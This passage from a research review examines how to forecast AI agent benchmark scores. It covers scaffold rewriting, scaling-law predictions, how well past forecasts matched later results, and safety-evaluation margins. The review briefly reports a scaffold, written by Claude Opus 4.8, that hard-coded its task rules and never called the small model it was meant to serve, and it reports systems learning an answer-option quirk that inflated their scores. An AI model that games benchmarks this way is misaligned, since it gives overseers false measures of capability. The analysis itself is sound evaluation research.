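| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

In ALFWorld, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a 503-line scaffold for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The success rate rose to 100%, but the program never called the small model. It followed hard-coded rules about where objects are usually found and how to heat, cool or clean them. The ability therefore came from Opus 4.8, which had put it into ordinary code. The large ALFWorld gain in *HarnessX* may have a similar cause, since a much stronger model wrote the scaffold there too.

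In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 questions used for the search included an option saying that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved. That option was right every time, and all three systems learned to choose it. The held-out questions had the same quirk, so testing on them did not expose it. With its rewritten scaffold, the 0.8-billion-parameter model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included the option, but only 22 of the other 71.

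The large remainder on SWE-bench is also less certain than it looks. In two of the five cases, Ding and colleagues found no overfitting and no effect of extra compute, yet the rewritten scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

Wang and colleagues compared scaffold rewriting with retries, allowing each method five attempts per task. Without access to the tests, the rewritten scaffolds averaged 67.4% on Terminal-Bench, slightly below a single attempt with the original scaffold and well below the 72.3% from choosing among five attempts. With the tests, rewriting solved 79.0% of tasks at least once in five rounds, compared with 82.0% for five separate attempts and 87.1% for repeatedly revising the answer.

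This comparison assigns the whole cost of rewriting to 89 tasks, whereas a scaffold that worked on new tasks would spread that cost over every later use. But in a separate test, Wang and colleagues developed scaffolds on some of the tasks and tried them on 34 others, where the average score was 63.2% both before and after rewriting.

Rewriting the scaffold worked better on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which give frequent feedback. Wang and colleagues let models revise their scaffold while playing and compared this with repeated attempts in a fixed scaffold, allowing 2,000 actions in each case. The score rose from 43.3% to 77.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1% to 38.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The models wrote new tools, such as one that compares successive frames of a game. But the fixed scaffold was an existing one, VISTA, with its memory feature turned off. Restoring that feature raised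 Opus 4.8's score to 59.3%, a gain nearly half as large as the one from revising the scaffold. Each scaffold was also used for only one game, so the result doesn't show whether the scaffolds would help in other games.

Some scaffolds transfer to models they were not written for. One scaffold from *Meta-Harness* (2026) raised the accuracy of five other models on 200 olympiad-level maths problems by an average of 4.7 points. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 9.8 points across six other models. However, the same scaffold helped on only some unseen benchmarks, and the paper leaves the statistical robustness of its results to future work.

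### Does a better optimiser steepen the trend?

For scaffold rewriting to add to the slope, newer models must write better scaffolds for the same working model. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, tested this at Scale AI. Each optimiser, the model that rewrites the scaffold, could run the equivalent of four full passes over each of two visible sets of tasks. It saw detailed results for one set and only average scores for the other. The researchers then tested its chosen scaffold on a third, hidden set and calculated

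normalised gain = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A gain of 0.5 therefore means that the optimiser closed half the distance to a perfect score.

On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, the original scaffold scored 34%. The oldest of five successive GPT releases raised the score to about 36% and the newest to about 66%, with the same model answering the questions throughout. The normalised gain rose with every release, from 0.03 to 0.49. In the equation for tool gains, g rose from about 0.1 to 1.3 while S stayed constant. Five releases of Claude Opus also improved overall, with gains between 0.37 and 0.59, but not at every step.

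This is good evidence that better models can make better tools for an old model, at least when the old scaffold is poor. Ursekar and colleagues deliberately started from simple, untuned scaffolds and ran the series of releases on only one benchmark. Gains elsewhere were usually smaller. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.18 with one coding scaffold and 0.29 with another, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored almost nothing. Opus 5's scores correspond to gains of 14 and 22 points on hidden tasks, whereas Wang and colleagues found no average gain on theirs. Opus 5 is a newer optimiser than any they used in that test, and it had more room to improve because it started from 24%, compared with 63% in their test.

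*HarnessOpt-Bench* compares each new scaffold with the original, not with retries that use as much compute, so some of the gain may come from extra compute. The rise across releases may also slow as optimisers run out of basic faults to fix. In *Evo-Bench*, GLM-5.2 improved scaffolds for three working models in separate runs, adding 15.3 points for the weakest, 13.8 for the middle one and 10.4 for the strongest. The gains are also smaller for stronger models when measured in log-odds. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern suggests that a forecaster should not add the full improvement in optimisers to the trend for the models that use the scaffolds they produce.

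## Can agent performance be predicted from measures of the underlying model?

Estimating how much each scaffold adds takes many paired runs, which are expensive. A cheaper approach is to predict the agent's score from the underlying model's results on ordinary tests, or simply from the model's release date. So far, such methods have predicted the general pace of progress and, when forecasters pool enough evidence, much of the ranking of models. They have been much worse at predicting a particular model's score in a particular scaffold.

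### From ordinary benchmarks to agent scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made use of the fact that benchmark scores tend to rise together. A model that does well on general knowledge usually also does well on maths and programming, so a few numbers can stand in for a long list of scores. Their method has three steps:

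1. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and several languages.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the variation, to extract three factors. The first, a general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the three together for about 97%. The second mainly reflects reasoning and the third programming.
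3. They fitted scores on harder tasks to these factors with an S-shaped curve:

score = h·σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here S₁ to S₃ are the model's three factors, the β values give the weight of each factor for the task, and α reflects how easy the task is. The constant h, which Ruan and colleagues kept between 0.8 and 1, rescales the curve. They call the result an observational scaling law because it uses existing models instead of new training runs. Within a family of models, the factors rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, but the curve depends only on the factors, so it also works for models whose compute is undisclosed.

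Ruan and colleagues tested the method on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. For each, they set aside the top 10% of models and fitted a curve to the rest. The test models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The curves predicted their scores accurately, although the models used for the fit were more than 10% weaker. HumanEval, the programming benchmark, had a large weight in both predictions.

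This test covers only three results from two models, both from 2023. The method has more support on tasks that don't involve agents. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up on tasks such as multiplying two-digit numbers and unscrambling words.

The formula also has no term for tools. Each fit covers a single benchmark with its own standard set-up, so α and the β values include any effect of the scaffold, and a new scaffold may need a new fit. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for plain answers, chain of thought, and chain of thought with a majority vote over five answers. Curves fitted to 47 weaker models predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. The benefit of chain of thought depended much more on model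 strength than the benefit of voting did. The gain from an enhancement can therefore be predictable even when it varies with model strength, as long as the enhancement itself stays the same.

The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to coding benchmarks includes the scaffold. It can predict how a model will perform in a scaffold it hasn't been tested with, but only if the data include that model in other scaffolds and that scaffold with other models. So it can't forecast how next year's model will perform until someone has run that model as an agent.

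### From a release date to an agent's score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published forecasts in February for agents built on models that did not yet exist. They predicted each benchmark score from the model's release date in two steps. First, they fitted a straight line to the leading models to predict a general measure of ability from release date. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve to all the models to predict the benchmark score from that measure.

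The measure of ability was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Almost every leading model has one, and the ratings have no upper limit.

Before making forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues tested six versions of the method on 38 older models and six benchmarks. They fitted each version to earlier models and predicted the scores of the best later ones. The typical error was 12.5 percentage points when they predicted scores directly from release date. It was 9.5 points when they used release date to predict Elo and then Elo to predict scores, and 8.2 when they replaced Elo with the first principal component of the other benchmarks. Both two-step versions had larger errors when they started from training compute instead of release date, and the version that used compute and Elo had the largest error, 19.7 points.

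These tests were easier than the real forecasts. None of the six benchmarks involved agents, and some of the periods that Pimpale and colleagues predicted were only two months long, while the real forecasts looked almost a year ahead.

For the agent benchmarks, they ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a Bash command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages. Their "low-elicitation" forecast used only these results, while their "high-elicitation" forecast also used the best results from public leaderboards, where scaffolds varied between entries.

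### Comparing the forecasts with later results

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 models in the simple scaffold would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents 87%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reportedly scored 76.8% in a simple scaffold. Anthropic reported 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The table compares these results with the forecast and with the Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores on which the forecast was based.

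| | Simple scaffold | Best agents | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, late 2024 | 33% | 62.2% | 1.2 |
| Forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% | 1.7 |
| Reported results near that date | 76.8% | 80.8% | 0.2 |

The low forecast of 54% was 23 points too low, or 1.0 in log-odds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month as the forecast, nearly reached 54% with the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent, and Claude 4 Opus, released three months later, easily passed it. The high forecast was 6 points too high, which is within the typical error of the earlier tests.

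Pimpale and colleagues were most wrong about the gap between the best agents and those using the simple scaffold. They expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026 and those using the simple scaffold to reach it in January 2028, which implies that better elicitation adds as much as nearly two years of progress in models. The reported gap is only 4 points, although it compares two different models. This agrees with other evidence that fuller scaffolds add less on routine software repair as models improve.

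Elo ratings probably contributed to the low forecast. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, GPT-4o and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same rating (1285 and 1284), but in the same scaffold GPT-4o solved 21% of the tasks and Claude solved 33%. OpenAI's o1 was rated about 50 points higher than Claude but solved only 34%. A rating based on short conversations evidently leaves out much of what makes a model good at repairing software, and developers have since trained their models heavily for that work.

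Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that reasoning models might improve faster than the trend they had fitted mainly to earlier kinds of model. The comparison is also imperfect because their limit of 50 messages may have lowered scores in a way that later scaffolds did not.

Faults in SWE-bench Verified make both misses less certain. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no correct solution could pass those tests, an agent that submitted only correct solutions could score at most about 84%, below the 87% forecast. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise scores and make the low forecast look worse than it was.

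The other two forecasts are weaker tests of the method. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 55% for the simple scaffold and 66% for the best agents. The best model in their simple scaffold had solved only 8 of 40 challenges, so they were extrapolating from the flat lower end of the curve, and one more success changes a score by 2.5 points. They attribute the small gap between the two forecasts to how little effort people had put into building scaffolds for Cybench. A forecast of the best agents made this way is therefore partly a forecast of how much effort people will put into scaffolds.

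RE-Bench measures research engineering in machine learning, on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026, and their best guess for reaching 1 was December 2026. The 95% interval for that date ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any result would have been compatible with it. They had scores for only eight models, all from METR, and did not know in detail which scaffold METR had used. If a later score from a different scaffold differs from the forecast, it is therefore unclear whether the trend was wrong or the scaffold changed the result.

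### From a capability index to a time horizon

Forecasters have also tried to predict METR's time horizons from the ECI, Epoch AI's combined score for each model. One forecaster did this in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, before METR had published its measurements. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the index and fitted the logarithm of the time horizon to the resulting scores of eight models from 2025.

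The new models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, had few published results, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 was the only benchmark with scores for both. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. But Opus 4.6 had a far longer predicted horizon because it scored very high on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ranked as the hardest test in the index. The forecaster suspected that the companies had published only their most flattering scores, and guessed that the two models would have similar horizons.

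Days later, Google published a long list of scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding them to the index lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had changed. METR's measurements, after its March correction, then put Opus 4.6 at about twice the time horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex, which matched the order in the original index rather than the recalculated one.

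The table compares these measurements with the forecaster's guess before the revision, the average guess of the forecaster's Twitter followers, and a prediction based only on the release date. That prediction starts from the 4.9 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 and doubles it every 89 days.

| Model | Followers | Forecaster | Date alone | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | 8.7 hours | about 12 hours |
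| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours | 8.7 hours | 5.8 hours |

The forecaster's two guesses missed in opposite directions, each by about half a doubling. An error of that size equals about six weeks of progress at the 89-day rate, or roughly five points on a benchmark where agents score 50%. The guesses were good forecasts of the general level of performance. But forecasts based on the release date alone were almost as accurate, because both models came out on the same day and the difficult part was predicting how they would differ.

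METR's measurements are uncertain at this length. A critic in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* calls METR's confidence intervals "egregious", and someone who appears to be on METR's staff agrees in a reply that they are large. Some of the apparent error in the forecasts may therefore be error in the measurements.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026) applies the same approach to two later models. Anthropic had started to publish its own version of the index, which adds results from its internal benchmarks, and the post uses values read off a chart. These values account for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons. The fit is this close partly because the range of models is wide, and any two quantities that rise steeply over the same period will correlate strongly. The post predicts a 50% horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude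 Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

METR has too few long tasks to check the second figure. The longest takes a human expert 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. For an early version of Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, which fits the prediction of 40 hours but would also fit 20 or 100. The same method predicted 80% horizons of 2.6 hours for Opus 4.7 and 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview. These predictions are better tests of the method because they are well within the range METR can measure.

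Different sets of tasks can give similar doubling times but very different time horizons for the same model. *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) estimates horizons from a separate machine-learning benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. But its horizon for Opus 4.6 is 37.7 hours, about three times METR's. A forecaster can apply the doubling time from one set of tasks to another with some confidence, but a forecast in hours applies only to the tasks used to make it.

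Expert judgement has not been a reliable substitute for these formulas. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher reports that forecasts she made in mid-January for software engineering in 2026 felt "much too conservative" a month later.

### Why rankings are easier to predict than scores

If a new scaffold adds the same amount to every agent's log-odds, all the scores change but the order stays the same. Rankings should therefore change less than scores when the scaffold changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested this with results from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The aim was to save money by running a new agent on only some of a benchmark's tasks and predicting its result on the whole benchmark.

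Ndzomga measured the accuracy of predicted rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match. The accuracy of predicted scores was measured by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average score for every agent. The table shows the best results under four conditions.

| Agents to predict | Rank correlation | R² for scores |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
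| Agents submitted later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Agents in a scaffold left out of the data | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of all agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

With an unfamiliar scaffold, the predictions still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the rank correlation stayed above 0.90 even though R² fell below zero. Rankings were most reliable when agents ran only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which left out 44% to 70% of the tasks.

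The drop in R² is weaker evidence about scaffolds than it first appears, because predictions were even worse for a random fifth of the agents, even though most of their scaffolds would usually also appear in the remaining data. Seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds each and between 13 and 38 agents, so some of the drop probably comes from small samples. The rankings also benefited from information that a forecaster with only measures of the underlying model would not have. Ndzomga's method uses the new agent's own results on some of the tasks, and those results count towards the full score it predicts.

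These are also rankings of complete systems. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examined how reliably nine benchmarks from HAL, the source of seven of Ndzomga's eight, rank the underlying models. Reliability here is the share of the variation in results that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Depending on the benchmark, it ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for underlying models.

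The difference comes from models that do unusually well or badly in particular scaffolds. That is useful information about a system but noise in a ranking of models, and testing more tasks in the same scaffolds doesn't remove it. With an unlimited number of tasks, the formula used by Hardy and colleagues becomes

reliability = V / (V + W/n)

where V is the variance between models, W is the variance due to how well particular models and scaffolds suit each other, and n is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, a single scaffold limits reliability to 0.5, however many tasks the tester adds, while three scaffolds raise the limit to 0.75. On Online Mind2Web, where Ndzomga could rank systems well, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models only from 0.148 to 0.153.

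Combining different benchmarks helps more. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimated each model's ability from the nine benchmarks, adjusting for its scaffolds and tasks, and compared the resulting ranking with results on four held-out agent benchmarks. On average, the estimates ordered about 89% of model pairs correctly, compared with 73% for a simple average of the scores. Three of the four comparisons covered only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The estimates also came from running the models as agents, so they can rank a new model only after someone has tested it with tools.

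## How should tools enter a capability forecast?

A forecaster can start from a trend in model performance and add a separate term for tools. This works only if the trend leaves the tools out, and published trends differ in how much of their effect they contain. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Name the target: the test, the date, the model, the scaffold and tools, the token budget and the number of attempts.
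2. Find out which scaffold and budget produced each past score.
3. Estimate the model slope from successive models in one fixed scaffold.
4. Estimate the tool offset from models that ran in both the old and the new scaffold, and the tool trend from one model that ran with tools of different dates.
5. Add the terms in log-odds, with their uncertainty, and convert to a percentage at the end.

The data often don't allow the third and fourth steps. If every model ran in the best scaffold of its day, the series gives only the sum of the model slope and the tool trend. That sum is still enough to forecast next year's best system, as long as both trends continue.

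### Counting tools twice

Suppose better models add 1.2 to the log-odds of success each year in a fixed scaffold, and better tools add another 0.3. Scores from each year's best scaffold rise by 1.5 a year. A forecaster who fits that trend and adds 0.3 a year for "unhobbling" counts the better tools twice, predicting a rise of 1.8 a year and a score that is 0.9 too high after three years. Scores from a fixed scaffold rise by only 1.2 a year because they include any skill with tools that developers have trained into the models but omit new tools. A forecaster who uses those scores needs to add the extra 0.3.

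A forecast can also double-count tools in its starting level. If the latest score already comes from a system with the better tools, adding their offset makes the forecast too high by that amount, even if the slope is accurate.

A change of scaffold partway through a series is harder to spot. If a two-year series starts in a simple scaffold and ends in one that raises results by 0.6, the fitted slope is about 1.5 a year instead of 1.2. Extending that line assumes a similar upgrade every two years. The forecaster can measure the scaffold's effect by running a few models in both scaffolds, then subtract it.

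### What METR's series contains

METR's time-horizon series comes close to keeping the scaffold fixed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran most models in one basic scaffold with Python, Bash commands and simple handling of long histories. They used a slightly different scaffold for o1-preview and o1, which struggled to use tools. GPT-2 could not run in the basic scaffold, so they scored it as zero on the longer tasks.

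METR later moved to other simple scaffolds and new testing software. It ran five models on the same tasks in both set-ups, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the old one. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old set-up and 6.0 minutes in the new one, a difference of 0.6 doublings. The current series still includes an early GPT-4 that METR could test only in the old set-up. If the old set-up helped that model as much as it helped GPT-4o, the true trend is steeper than the published one, but only slightly, because horizons doubled about 6.5 times between that GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

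The choice of tasks matters more. When METR revised its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (95% interval 107 to 161).

METR's slope therefore reflects little progress in scaffolds, but that doesn't justify adding much to a forecast for them. Claude Code and Codex gave no significant gain on these tasks, and METR saw no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Kwa and colleagues note that an agent can solve every task in their longer suite by editing text through a command line, so new connections to outside services would not lengthen the measured horizon.

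### What the Epoch Capabilities Index contains

The ECI combines benchmarks that are usually run without tools, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, with benchmarks that require an agent, such as OSWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, up from 41 in an earlier version. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example from different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the highest.

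The index's formula has no term for scaffolds, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* confirms that benchmark scores are its only data. If a better scaffold raised every model's score on a benchmark, the benchmark would look easier and the models' ratings would barely change. If only newer models used the better scaffold, they would look more capable and the index would rise faster. Because the index doesn't separate past tool gains from other gains, adding a full unhobbling term would count an unknown part of the tool gains twice.

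METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 inputs to the ECI, so a close fit between the two is partly circular. A forecaster should remove the horizons from the index before using it to predict them.

Differences in test settings can change a score by as much as a tool offset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's developer reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. The gap is 0.4 in log-odds.

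### Old models in the published record

Academic papers are a risky source of starting scores because they often test models that are behind the frontier. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied work such as medicine, law and coding. Among the 12,668 papers it could score, the best model in each paper was a median of 10.45 ECI points behind the best model available when the test took place. That is about nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

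The size of the gap depends heavily on assumed test dates. Most papers did not say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed they took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.84, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median was 3.52, though researchers who report dates may be more careful about which models they test.

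The audit also found that the gap widened by about 4 points a year, so plotting the scores in these papers by publication date underestimates the rate of progress. Plotting each score by the model's release date removes this error, because an old model's score is still a valid point on the trend.

Missing information about tools is harder to correct for. Among the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 5.6% of those that tested a tool-capable model reported whether it had tools. For the rest, a forecaster can't tell whether to add an offset to the scores.

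### A forecast one year ahead

Consider an illustrative benchmark on which the best current model scores 40% in an old, simple scaffold. The model slope is 1.2 log-odds a year, and a better set of tools is worth 0.6 today. A score of 40% is −0.41 in log-odds, so the better tools would already raise it to 55%. The forecast for next year depends on what happens to their advantage:

| Assumption about tools | Log-odds in a year | Forecast |
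|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 0.79 | 69% |
| Better tools, but half the offset fades | 1.09 | 75% |
| Better tools, and the offset holds | 1.39 | 80% |
| The offset holds and newer tools add 0.3 | 1.69 | 84% |

Two published trends give slopes close to 1.2. In the logistic formula that METR uses, the log-odds of success on tasks of a fixed length rise each year by

β × ln 2 × 365 / (doubling time in days)

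With a β of 0.6, a doubling time of 131 days gives a yearly slope of 1.2. In Epoch AI's formula, the yearly slope is the yearly rise in ECI multiplied by the benchmark's own slope. A rise of 14 points a year gives a yearly slope of 1.1 on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML but 2.9 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. A forecaster should therefore estimate the slope for each benchmark rather than use a general one.

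The next table starts from the 80% forecast and changes one assumption at a time.

| Uncertain assumption | Range | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Model slope | 0.8 to 1.7 a year | 73% to 87% |
| Whether the 40% already includes the better tools | yes or no | 69% or 80% |
| Share of the offset that remains | half to all | 75% to 80% |
| Tool trend | 0 to 0.3 a year | 80% to 84% |

The model slope affects the forecast most. Its range comes from METR's doubling times of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024, so the choice of starting year alone moves the forecast by 14 points. The slope also matters more in longer forecasts. After three years, the forecasts from the two slopes differ by 2.7 in log-odds and those from the two tool trends by 0.9, while a mistake about the starting scaffold still shifts the forecast by only 0.6.

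Suppose the forecaster expects 0.45 of the offset to remain and newer tools to add 0.15, which again gives a central forecast of 80%. If the standard errors are 0.25 for the slope, 0.2 for the remaining offset and 0.15 for the tool trend, and the errors are independent, the combined standard error is 0.35 and the 95% interval runs from 67% to 89%. The interval would be narrower if the slope came from a series in which scaffolds had also improved, because overestimating the slope would then tend to go with underestimating the tool trend.

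### Measuring the terms

The cheapest way to improve the estimate of the slope is to run several generations of models in one scaffold with the same budget. Measuring how the offset fades requires at least four sets of runs, with an old and a new model each tested in an old and a new scaffold. Data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard partly fit this design, since Gundlach, Brown and colleagues note that the leaderboard typically pairs a specialised scaffold with a general-purpose one on each benchmark.

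Detecting that an offset has faded takes far more data than detecting the offset. At the scores in the example, an offset of 0.6 would be two standard errors above zero with about 90 independent tasks. Detecting that half of it had faded would take about 800 tasks in each of the four sets. Running the same tasks in every set reduces these numbers, but many agent benchmarks have 100 tasks or fewer. Forecasters will therefore often have almost no evidence about next year's offset, even when they have a usable estimate of today's.

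To measure the tool trend, a tester has to run an old model with new tools. The tester must therefore either use an open model or start testing before the developer withdraws the model.

### How inference budgets change the forecast

A larger token budget can raise a score as much as better tools can. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a single ReAct-style scaffold. They raised the budgets well above the usual ones, had the scaffold summarise long histories, and let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the runs, they told the models whether each answer was right. The last column of the table converts the average gains to a common scale, assuming that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the budget.

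| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |

TerminalBench scores rose little because the budget increased by only about a third. SWE-Bench Pro scores had nearly levelled off. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it covers only 12 problems.

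Some of these gains come from guessing. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to tell which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the models received feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not. Only users who can recognise a right answer can therefore get the full gain.

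In the worked example, a tenfold larger budget that raised today's 40% to 52% would add about 0.5 in log-odds. If that gain held for a year, the forecast would rise from 80% to 87%. Adding this gain to a tool offset would count the larger budget twice if the offset came from a comparison in which the new scaffold also used ten times as many tokens.

The budget can also change the slope of the trend. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early as the budget grew, while later models mostly kept improving. A trend fitted to small-budget scores will then understate progress for users who spend heavily. Newer models also used fewer output tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks, so they can solve more tasks on a fixed budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over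 a range of budgets and comparing models at equal budgets. A forecaster can likewise fit one trend line for an ordinary budget and another for the largest plausible one.

### When to abandon a smooth trend

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, concludes that extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus because it assumes continuity. Reasoning models are a recent breakthrough of this kind. According to Epoch AI, the leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since they appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. On WeirdML, the difference is about 0.6 in log-odds a year, as much as the whole tool offset in the example.

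Such a break is hard to date even afterwards. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its own index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and the acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. A single score far above the trend line also can't show whether progress has jumped once or become permanently faster. Until several later models have run in the same scaffold, a forecaster should project both a parallel line at a higher level and a steeper line.

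A tool that makes a class of tasks possible for the first time needs different treatment, because a score of zero gives no slope to extend. It helps to split the score into two parts:

score = share of tasks that are possible × success rate on those tasks

Suppose 40% of a set of travel tasks require a payment that agents cannot yet make, and agents complete 70% of the rest, for an overall score of 42%. If a payment tool becomes available and agents do equally well on the blocked tasks, the score jumps to 70%. With an even chance that this happens within a year, the average forecast is 56%, which is far from both possible scores. The forecaster should instead give both scores and the probability of each, and use a smooth trend only for the success rate on tasks that agents have the tools to complete. Testers can estimate success on the blocked tasks before the real tool exists by giving the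 agent a simulated payment service.

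## How large a margin should a safety evaluation leave for later tools?

When a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, the result applies to the tools available at the time. People may use the model for years, and a better scaffold, a new service or a larger token budget may make it more capable. An evaluator can allow for this by leaving a safety margin between the measured capability and the level that would be dangerous.

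Davidson and colleagues call this margin a safety buffer. They treat any measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound, and suggest that protective measures, such as restricting access, should start before the measured capability reaches the dangerous level. Their example is a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

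Raising a success rate from 10% to 50% requires an increase of 2.2 in log-odds, which is more than most scaffold changes have produced. But users can already close part of that gap without any new tool by trying more than once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a user who can recognise a success has a better than even chance of getting one within seven independent attempts.

### METR's protocol

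METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks on its own. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers one to four minutes, and each later level covers tasks four times as long, up to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds up the averages to get L, and converts the sum into a horizon in hours:

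H = 4^L / 60

A model that scores 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and zero above them, has an L of about 3.3 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. The horizon doubles when L rises by 0.5, for example if the model gains ten percentage points on each of five levels.

The evaluator then raises the score to allow for later improvements and compares it with a threshold for the planned action. A developer that only stores the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) has to allow for theft, while one that publishes them has to allow for other people's fine-tuning. METR did not feel able to defend a full set of thresholds and offered only a very conservative bound. Below a one-hour horizon, none of the actions it considered seemed likely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Leading models now have horizons of many hours, so evaluators can no longer rely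 on that bound and have to estimate how much to raise the score.

Companion guidelines by METR (2024) try to capture some later improvement in the score itself. Evaluators first give the model the best tools and scaffold they can, then sort its remaining failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy, general fix, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. The evaluator fixes them or counts the run as a success.
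- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. The evaluator tries to remove them on practice tasks but leaves them as failures in the final test.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. The evaluator may treat them either way.

Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their margin is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to beat their result. METR called the guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

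This procedure can catch a badly configured browser, but it provides little information about tools that nobody has built. If a task fails because the right tool would be laborious to create, the guidelines class it as a real failure and the score stays low, so the margin has to cover that case separately.

### Two parts of the margin

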